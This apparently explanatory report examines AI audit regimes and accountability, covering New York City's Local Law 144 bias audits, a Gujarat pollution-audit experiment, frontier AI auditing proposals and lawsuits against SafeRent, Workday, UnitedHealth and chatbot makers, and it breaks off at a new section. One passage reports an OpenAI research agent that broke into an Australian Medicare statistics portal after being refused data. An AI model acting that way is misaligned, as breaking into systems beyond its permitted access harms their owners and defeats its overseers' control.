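The City Council passed the law, known as Local Law 144, in 2021. It covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), software counts only if the employer does one of the following with its output:

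- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's

The law covers software used in early screening as well as in the final decision. According to the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), it does not cover software that searches for people who have not yet applied.

A covered employer may use the software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the software, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process if the employer offers one, but the employer does not have to.

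The auditor cannot have helped build, sell or use the software, and cannot work for the employer or the AI vendor or have a financial stake in either. The city keeps no list of approved auditors.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the maximum at $547,500 a year, but adds that the law is unclear about whether each applicant or job posting is a separate violation.

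An employer can keep using the software whatever the audit finds. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and the department passes discrimination complaints to the city's human rights commission.

### What an impact ratio measures

The central figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's worked example, the software selects 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7%, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6%. White applicants have the highest rate, so the ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, for each race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two.

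US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

The only ratio below 0.8 in the city's example is 0.79, for Native American women. The software selects 7 of the 17, and selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does. The summary would still have to show how many Native American women applied and their selection rate, so a determined reader could work out the ratio.

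Impact ratios don't measure whether the software chose the right people. A program that rejected half of all applicants at random would score close to 1 for every large group while turning away half of the best candidates. The required ratios also cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit can miss a program that rejects older or disabled applicants.

If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers often use a much higher cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, meaning the rates are equal. If the employer then interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, and the impact ratio for women at the interview stage is 0.25.

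Missing data can also change the result. The city's example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, show how to calculate the possible effect by assuming that all the missing people belong to one group and that the software selected either none or all of them. For Black applicants in the city's example, the selection rate could be as low as 170 ÷ 640 or as high as 420 ÷ 640, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

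Gerchick and colleagues collected all the public audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these 116 audits, 83% were missing the race or sex of some applicants. In the audits that included the number of these applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

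Some audits also revealed little about real hiring because of the data they used. If an employer has too few records, an auditor may use "test data", for which the city sets no requirements. One audit used imaginary applicants with scores from a random-number generator. Auditors can also pool records from several employers that use the same software, even if they hire for different jobs. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit.

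Auditors have noticed these problems too. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe the difficulties their audit firm had when it built software for the law, including data requirements, the choice of groups and the impact ratio itself. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) point out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

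### Employers that posted nothing

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices as a job seeker might. The students spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and some may have sent notices only to applicants, while the students did not apply. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell University students, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

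Employers can also decide for themselves that the law does not cover them. Suppose two companies buy the same résumé-scoring program. One ranks applicants by score alone and needs an audit. The other gives the score 45% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 55%, and needs no audit, even if the recruiter sees the score before rating the applicant. Applicants cannot see these weights and have no formal way to challenge the employer's decision. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

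One company told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Luan and colleagues modelled this response to liability in medicine. Whether it helps applicants depends on how the people who replace the software choose among them.

An employer that knows the law applies may still prefer to post nothing. Suppose an audit finds a ratio of 0.7, and posting it would raise the chance of losing a $2 million discrimination case by five percentage points. Posting would then add $100,000 in expected liability. If the city imposed the maximum fine on one in fifty employers that posted nothing, the expected cost of not posting would be $10,950. Several auditors said clients had paid for audits of software the law covered and then declined to publish the results. Another employer took down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students' search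 began, though nobody outside the company knows why.

The published results were mostly good, as we would expect if employers withheld the bad ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule, but some auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. The auditors' impression is weak evidence on its own, because they sell audits and could not share their clients' data.

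Gerchick and colleagues seem to report the opposite, that 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference comes from counting audits rather than individual ratios. An audit in the city's format has 23 ratios. If nine in every 386 ratios were below 0.8 and these were scattered at random, about 42% of such audits would still contain at least one. The later sample was also much larger.

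Posting audits remained uncommon in the law's second year. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, and found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The reports were hard to find partly because employers post them on their own websites and don't file them anywhere else.

### What the auditors saw

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked on these audits or knew the law well. Most liked the law's aims but did not think it worked. Those who had followed the drafting said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied for the narrow definition of a covered tool. In public comments on the rules, civil-society groups warned that this definition would let employers exempt themselves. Some of the researchers had submitted such comments, so they were not neutral observers.

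The law puts every duty on the employer, but the AI vendor often holds the data. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial" party, and others said that confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access. Burnat and Davidson's model predicts that this dependence on the vendor will weaken an audit.

Even when auditors have good access, they and their clients have a lot of freedom in how they handle the data. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could "pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on its applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. City guidance forbids guessing applicants' sex or race.

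The interviewees disagreed about what independence means. Many of them audited companies they already worked with, and some also sold those clients advice on improving their systems or preparing for an audit. Two said the advice paid better than the audits, and both refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor should not give advice. American law bars financial auditors of listed companies from selling their clients certain other services, but this market had no comparable rule. Some early audits came from another department of the employer's own company.

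Closer relationships between auditors and their clients may have benefits. One auditor said that helping clients manage their data made a better audit possible, and another said the audits had prompted staff to discuss how their company should use AI. An employer might then fix a biased tool without publishing an unfavorable result. But Groves and colleagues found little sign that applicants' interests influenced the audits. One interviewee described the needs of candidates as "so different from the needs of an enterprise" that the firm could not be expected to serve both.

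### Two complaints in two years

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints, and it received two, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by making twelve calls to 311, the city's public hotline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

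A working hotline might not have produced many more complaints. The city asks people to give the name and type of the software and explain the suspected violation, and an applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know either. Wright and colleagues also note that applicants cannot sue under the law itself.

The department had looked at 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies posted the results. All 32 came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the sample left out the employers most likely to be hiding something, and neither figure is an estimate of how many employers break the law.

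The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the state had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

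Local Law 25, the New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Other states are moving away from audits. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 borrows from New York City's hiring law but requires notices instead of bias audits. Legislators dropped an earlier provision that would have made employers state the main reasons for an adverse decision. A rejected applicant would need those reasons to contest the decision. In Illinois, it has been a civil rights violation since January 2026 for an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited it.

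### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The New York studies cannot show whether audits would be more honest if employers did not hire the auditors, because no employer there has tried another arrangement. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested this question with industrial pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

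Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured emissions and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed a certificate, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. Yet plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the measurements themselves cost, so presumably some auditors never took them.

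The researchers and the regulator enrolled all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned half to a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Independent technical teams made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
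4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the backchecks.

Checking even one reading in five can deter auditors from inventing readings, because if an auditor invents ten, there is an 89% chance that a team will repeat at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. Backchecks at the same plants showed that 29% of audit readings falsely put the plant within the limit. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually did.

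The new system cut false passes by 80%, or 23 percentage points. The result held when the researchers compared the two sets of reports from each auditor who worked under both systems at the same time. The same people therefore reported more honestly when the plant was not their customer.

The researchers also measured emissions at every plant about six months after the last audit, and average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary.) The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues think they did so because they expected the regulator to get accurate reports, and the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

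The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one mattered. For example, paying auditors from a pool might achieve little without backchecks. Evidence from the second year suggests that the bonus for accuracy had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus.

India has since adopted part of the design. National rules from August 2025 introduced registered environmental auditors, and Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) reports that they are assigned to projects at random. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility and public participation.

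### What a regulator of AI could copy

The conflict of interest is the same in New York as it was in Gujarat, and the fee arrangement would be easy to change. Suppose 400 employers each need an audit that costs $10,000. If each pays $12,000 into a pool, the money will cover every audit and let a second auditor repeat one in five. The regulator would assign the auditors, so an employer unhappy with a result could not switch to another auditor.

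Backchecks are harder to copy, because they need a measure that two auditors can take independently and compare. In a pollution audit, a second team can sample the same chimney for the same chemical. The impact ratio is close to such a measure, since two auditors with the same hiring records should get the same number. But New York lets the employer and auditor decide which records to use. They could choose an unusually good six months, and a second auditor using the same records would confirm only that the ratio was calculated correctly. Before backchecks could work, the regulator would have to specify the period, the jobs and the cut-off score.

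Many harms from AI systems have no agreed measure. Nobody can check how well rejected applicants would have done in the job. Two auditors who ask a leasing chatbot about housing vouchers may phrase their questions differently and get different answers. Where the law defines a wrong answer, a regulator could write a standard set of questions and have housing lawyers grade the replies. It would be much harder to agree on how to score a companion chatbot that makes a lonely user more dependent on it.

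An AI vendor may also update its model between the audit and the backcheck, whereas a factory usually has the same chimney two weeks later. A fair comparison would require the vendor to keep the audited version available.

More honest auditing might not help New York's applicants much even with a perfect measure, because the city's law lacks two other features of Gujarat's system. Gujarat's regulator knew which plants needed an audit, based on what they made and how much waste water they released. It also received every report and could fine or close a plant, or cut off its water and electricity. New York's employers decide for themselves whether Local Law 144 covers them, and publishing a bad result does not violate it. If the city added only pooled fees and backchecks, bad results would become more likely, and employers would have a stronger reason to decide that the law did not apply to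 them.

### Who could start, see or use an AI audit

Proposals for AI audits differ in how much they would involve the people affected. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three colleagues drew on audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental regulation to argue that audits alone were unlikely to make companies accountable, and that the surrounding institutions had to give third parties a real role. They proposed, among other things, a national incident reporting system to help decide what to audit. A group of rejected tenants who suspected that a score was to blame could then prompt an audit without first proving anything in court.

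More recent proposals focus on the companies that build the most capable models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside experts to use confidential information to check these companies' safety and security claims. Evaluators now usually work under private contracts, and the AI company has considerable influence over the scope, timing and publication of their work. Evaluators may worry that if they publish harsh findings, they will lose access to the next model.

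To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit. Their proposal also calls for standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

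They discuss several replacements for fees paid by the audited company, including a pool run by a regulator, an industry levy and payment by insurers, but recommend none yet because there is so little evidence. They find payment by insurers promising because insurers want accurate estimates of risk. But insurers price the risk of claims, and rejected applicants seldom bring them.

Eight evaluation groups, including METR and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards, and have published the first, AEF-1. Shared standards could make it harder for an AI company to play one evaluator off against another. But they would not by themselves let members of the public request an evaluation, because evaluators still need the company's agreement to see anything confidential.

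The table compares what an affected person could do under New York's law, the Gujarat experiment and the proposal by Brundage and colleagues.

| System | Start an audit | See the result | Use the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | No, but anyone can complain that an audit is missing | A summary, if the employer posts it | As evidence in a discrimination claim |
| Gujarat experiment | No; the rules required one every year | The report went to the plant and the regulator | Through the regulator, which could penalise the plant |
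| Frontier AI Auditing | Not directly, though a serious incident could lead to a new review | A summary or redacted report | Mainly to judge whether to trust the company |

The audits Brundage and colleagues propose would cover some harms to ordinary people, such as false medical information and chatbots that encourage self-harm, but they would do little for most rejected applicants. The proposal covers developers whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the best, which leaves out a company that sells only a tenant-screening score. If an employer builds a hiring tool on one of the leading models, the audit would examine the model's developer, not the cut-off score the employer chose.

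Gujarat's residents didn't need to start or read an audit to breathe cleaner air, because the regulator acted for them and a plant's emission cuts helped everyone nearby. Similarly, an employer that corrects a biased model helps the next group of applicants. But someone the old model rejected still has to learn about the error and get the decision reopened, and none of the three systems in the table provides for that.

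## Cases in which affected people challenged an AI system

Some people have managed to get an AI system's decision about them reopened, or at least examined in court. Their cases concern home care, nursing care, rented housing, jobs, student grants and chatbots. They differ in how people found out about the software, who produced the technical evidence, who paid for it and what changed afterwards.

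### Care cut by software

In 2016 Arkansas stopped letting nurses decide how many hours of home help a state programme gave disabled and elderly people. Nurses instead entered answers to a long questionnaire into software, which sorted each person into a group with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. People noticed the change because they could compare their new hours with their old ones, whereas a rejected job applicant has no earlier decision to compare.

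Legal Aid of Arkansas, a nonprofit that represents poor clients for free, sued the state. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the lawsuit exposed two mistakes. The software supplier had installed a version that left out problems caused by diabetes, and a coding error for cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few.

A state judge struck down Arkansas's system in 2018 because the state had not properly notified the public of the new rule, not because of the system's mistakes. The ruling helped everyone in the programme because it removed the rule itself, even though most federally funded legal aid groups cannot bring class actions. But landlords and employers have no similar duty to publish their scoring rules in advance, so a rejected applicant could not win on the same grounds.

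UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients in Medicare Advantage would need nursing or rehabilitation care. Medicare Advantage is the part of US public health insurance for older people that private insurers run. Patients got a notice that their coverage was ending, and few knew about the program until the news site STAT investigated it in 2023. Families sued that November, including one that had paid about $150,000 for a relative's care.

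The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal their denials and that those who do win more than 90% of the time. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and about 18 reversals. Patients with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials is probably lower than 90%. But if even a fifth of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, nearly 2,000 patients would have lost care they were due without appealing.

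UnitedHealth says the program does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that medical staff would make the decisions. The families therefore have to prove that the software replaced the staff in making decisions, not that its predictions were inaccurate.

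The federal Medicare agency made the main change in the rules before the suit, in an April 2023 rule that required insurers to consider each patient's own circumstances. The best public figures on denials also came from outside the suit, from a Senate subcommittee that obtained documents from the insurers. It reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise coincided with more automation, but that does not prove automation caused it.

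### A tenant score that left out vouchers

Mary Louis, a voucher holder in Massachusetts, learned about the software in her case from an email saying that a third-party screening service had turned her down. The service was SafeRent, whose settlement gives tenants a say in who validates its next score.

The flaw she complained of was visible without access to the model's internals. According to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the tenants, the score gave no weight to housing vouchers, although public authorities pay on average more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent. At 73%, the authority would pay $1,095 of a $1,500 rent and the tenant would pay $405. The score still treated the tenant's credit history as if the tenant owed the whole rent, and landlords could not adjust the score.

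SafeRent argued that landlords made the final decision, and the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the tenants against that defence, ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reports. SafeRent also argued that vouchers did not remove all the risk of renting to someone with a poor credit history or a past eviction, according to Jurimatic's *Mary Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC, et al*.

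The National Consumer Law Center and Greater Boston Legal Services (GBLS), both nonprofits, shared the legal work with Cohen Milstein. GBLS announced the settlement in *Preliminary Approval of Settlement Granted in Ground-Breaking Discrimination Class Action* (2024). SafeRent agreed to pay $2.275 million. The *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) covers two groups of Massachusetts applicants, one defined by income and the other made up of Black and Hispanic voucher holders who lost housing because of their score.

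The changes to the product will last five years, of which about three remain. Before SafeRent supplies a score, it must have the landlord certify that the applicant does not hold a voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). This removes voucher holders from the scoring system instead of making the score accurate for them. A landlord can still reject a voucher holder after reading the credit report, but a person now has to make that judgement.

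### Bias tests that applicants cannot see

Derek Mobley had to work out for himself that software might be involved in rejecting his job applications. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the recruiting platform of Workday, an AI vendor, and got none. According to the *Mobley v. Workday order* (2024), he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability. In 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally let people aged 40 and over join him in a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must sign up for.

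Private law firms are running the case. One of them, Wiggins Childs, used *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026) to advertise for people to join before the March 2026 deadline, and more than 15,000 did. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job-discrimination law, also backed Mobley early in the case but later deleted the guidance it had relied on, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

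Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they "do not harm protected groups", as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. Mobley's lawyers asked for the test data, and in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain why the judge thought attorney-client privilege protected the data:

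- Workday's lawyers had chosen the data.
- The purpose of the tests was legal advice and not business use.
- Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator.

Workday had published a fact sheet that said it tested for bias. The judge held that mentioning the tests outside court did not waive the privilege. Under that ruling, a vendor can tell its customers that it tests for bias while withholding the results from the people the tests are meant to protect.

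The reasoning also discourages vendors from giving test results to their engineers to improve the product, or showing them to a regulator, because either would make the results harder to keep secret. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing. But some companies might not test at all without the privilege. Meredith Whittaker has described lawyers blocking internal audits for fear of what they would find. Nobody outside Workday knows whether its results were good or bad.

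The applicants had trouble getting other evidence too. According to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), the magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not control its customers' hiring records, because under its contracts each customer owns its own data. Some of those customers had already told Mobley's lawyers to ask Workday for them. The judge did order Workday to hand over the statistics on its own workforce that it had compiled for federal agencies, since it uses the same tools itself.

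In November Workday asked Judge Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argued that the applicants' expert had not analysed age, because the records the applicants obtained did not contain it. Workday also argued that most of the 15,000 applicants had no evidence that its AI had ever scored them. Applicants reported the same rejections or silence whether employers had switched on a disputed feature (112 employers) or not (nearly 500).

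That last point may help Workday, but we would also expect it if applicants cannot tell whether software scored them. The hearing is on March 9, 2027. If the group breaks up, most of its members will have only individual claims that cost more to prove than they are worth.

More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates, but the case has changed the law. Lin ruled in March 2026 that the federal age-discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees from practices with a discriminatory effect, HR Dive (2026) reports. In June she allowed people living outside California to proceed with claims under California law. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* notes that she treated Workday as a company that may have taken part in hiring decisions, not just supplied software. CDF Labor Law now tells employers to test regularly for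 discriminatory effects and to negotiate access to the vendor's test results. If employers follow that advice, the suit will have increased demand for evaluation before a court decides it.

### What researchers measure and what a court needs

Academic researchers have published many ways to measure bias, but few are easy to use in a lawsuit. Researchers typically test whether a model is equally accurate for two groups, but a US disparate-impact claim concerns a practice that disproportionately excludes one group. Even if the company justifies the practice, the claimant can argue that another method would serve the company as well with less harm.

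Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, looked at 15 US legal actions, including those against SafeRent and Workday. They identified five problems on which research could help more:

1. **Finding a less discriminatory model that is equally accurate.** Suppose 1,000 people under 40 and 1,000 older people apply for a job, and a score picks 140 of the younger group and 60 of the older. The impact ratio is 0.43. If a second model picked 105 and 95 people who were just as good, the ratio would be 0.90 and the employer would struggle to defend the first model. But the claimant needs the employer's data to build the second one.
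2. **Following bias from one stage to the next.** A score may decide which applications a recruiter reads, and the recruiter may then decide who gets an interview.
3. **Measuring the size of the effect in a way a court accepts.** Chien and colleagues say computer scientists rely too much on the four-fifths rule, which is only one part of the legal test.
4. **Working without the model or its data**, which the company usually holds.
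5. **Working without records of race, age or disability**, as Mobley's expert had to.

One of the 15 cases needed no statistics. The EEOC accused the tutoring company iTutor of using software that rejected women over 55 and men over 60. According to the agency, an applicant discovered this by reapplying with a later birth date and getting an interview. iTutor settled for $365,000 in 2023. This method works on a fixed age limit, but an applicant who got a different result from a hiring model the second time would not know whether age was the reason.

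Regulators can sometimes get a company to change its software. Meta paid the Justice Department a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, over housing advertisements on Facebook. It also had to replace part of its system for choosing who saw them, which mattered much more than the penalty for a company of its size.

### A Dutch agency that supplied its own records

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used an algorithm between 2012 and 2023 to choose which students to investigate for wrongly claiming a larger grant for living away from home. The algorithm, which did not use machine learning, gave higher risk scores to younger students, those in vocational education and those who lived near their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored more than 350,000 students and led to unequal treatment of students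 with a non-European migration background.

The students could not see this pattern. Dutch journalists exposed it in 2023 after defence lawyers told them that nearly all of their accused clients had a migration background. The nonprofit Algorithm Audit then examined the algorithm. It needed both DUO's scores and the national statistics office's totals by country of birth and origin, because DUO's records did not show students' origins. In 2024 the education minister apologised and announced a €61 million compensation plan.

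Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, later tried to find the same disparity without data on origin. Their software starts with all the students in one group, splits it in two, and then repeatedly splits whichever group varies most on the chosen measure, here whether the algorithm labelled a student high-risk. Finally, it uses separate records to test whether the most unusual group really differs from everyone else, with a stricter statistical threshold to limit false alarms.

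The software flagged a group that contained more vocational students living near their parents, which matched the students the earlier audit had found at a disadvantage. The software cannot establish on its own that treating such a group differently is discrimination, and the researchers present it as a starting point for human experts.

The tool is free and has a web version for people who cannot program, but users still need the organisation's records. DUO's cooperation was decisive, and it came after public exposure. A private company in the same position could have fought the challenge in court, as Workday did.

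### Chatbots and young users

Lawsuits over harm to young chatbot users offer better evidence that legal pressure makes companies protect people. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Both companies added protections around the time of the suits.

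| When | Pressure on the companies | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | The company announces changes for minors and describes a recently added pop-up with a suicide helpline |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Three days later, it announces a separate model for teenagers |
| August and September 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI, and state attorneys general write to AI companies about children | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
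| September to November 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies, and California passes a law on companion chatbots | Character.AI stops open-ended chats for under-18s |

The timing does not prove that the suits caused the changes. Character.AI had already added its pop-up when Garcia sued, and a new model takes longer than three days to build. The suits may have affected when the company announced these measures more than whether it built them. Character.AI attributed the ban on open-ended chats to news reports and questions from regulators. But the families' cases led to much of that coverage, and Garcia campaigned for the California law, so the suits probably contributed indirectly.

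OpenAI's parental controls have the clearest link to a particular case. The Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content and that nobody stepped in. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. These alerts can give information the company was already collecting to someone who can help the child.

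These families had advantages that rejected applicants lack. They found the conversations on their children's devices. Liability for a death can be large, and product liability law covers bodily injury. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including claims that the chatbot was a defective product. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

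Even with chatbots, the evidence can be incomplete. Bot Mutiny describes a lawsuit involving Google's Gemini and a 13-year-old girl. The suit relies on her school's records of her searches, which show Gemini's replies only where she pasted or repeated them. The complaint accuses Google of withholding the rest.

### Who hears about what monitoring finds

An incident in Australia raises the same question about who receives a warning, although it didn't involve a decision about a person. In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal AI agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

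OpenAI had a record of what the agent did, but its security team did not document the breach until about 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, four weeks later, on 10 September. The message went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff first read it the next afternoon. The email came 84 days after the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

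OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) covers the government's angry response. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information, so the delay may have harmed nobody. But OpenAI knew for four weeks about a hole in a government system that the agency could have closed.

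Better monitoring might have shortened the first eight weeks, but not the next four, because OpenAI owned the finding and decided when to pass it on.

Public bodies can also be slow to report breaches. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. An earlier audit found that Services Australia had reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator at least 50 days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027. A deadline for notifying the owner of a breached system would address these delays more directly than a requirement to buy monitoring software.

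### How far the cases can be trusted

The table sets out where the information and money came from in the six main groups of cases.

| Case | How people found out | Technical evidence | Who paid for the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas home care | They got fewer hours | State records and court testimony | A legal aid group |
| UnitedHealth | News reports | The insurer's documents | Private lawyers |
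| SafeRent | A rejection email | What the score left out | A law firm and two nonprofits |
| Workday | Many rejections, some very fast | Still in dispute | Private law firms |
| DUO | Journalists and defence lawyers | The agency's records and national statistics | Newsrooms at first, then public bodies |
| Chatbots | Conversations on the child's device | The conversations | Private lawyers, some with nonprofits |

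The public record shows no commercial evaluation, guardrail or audit product that helped the affected people in any of these cases. Workday cited its own tests in its defence, and the Raines cited OpenAI's internal flags against the company. The DUO software, which came closest to helping, was free and developed by a nonprofit.

These cases are a poor sample of the harm AI systems do. Chien and colleagues searched legal databases, government websites and the wider web and found only 15 US actions that suited their study. Cases reach the public record when someone notices the harm and finds a lawyer or a journalist, so they include deaths and sudden cuts in care but few ordinary rejections.

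Settlements can end a case before a court decides whether an AI system caused harm. SafeRent settled before trial, so no court ruled on whether its score discriminated. Character.AI also settled, so no jury has decided what its chatbot contributed to Sewell Setzer's death.

The sample also omits harms that safety tools prevented. If an employer tests a hiring model, finds that it rejects older applicants and corrects it before anyone applies, no applicant is harmed and there is no lawsuit. We therefore can't learn from court records whether such successes are common or very rare. Employers' test results could help answer that, but after the Workday ruling, employers' lawyers have a reason to keep those results privileged.

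## Public and charitable money for tools that serve affected people

Legal aid groups, newsrooms and nonprofits did much of the work in the court cases, and they depend heavily on grants and public money. Affected people rarely sue or buy safety tools, so governments and charities are the obvious alternative customers.

### Why such tools lack paying customers

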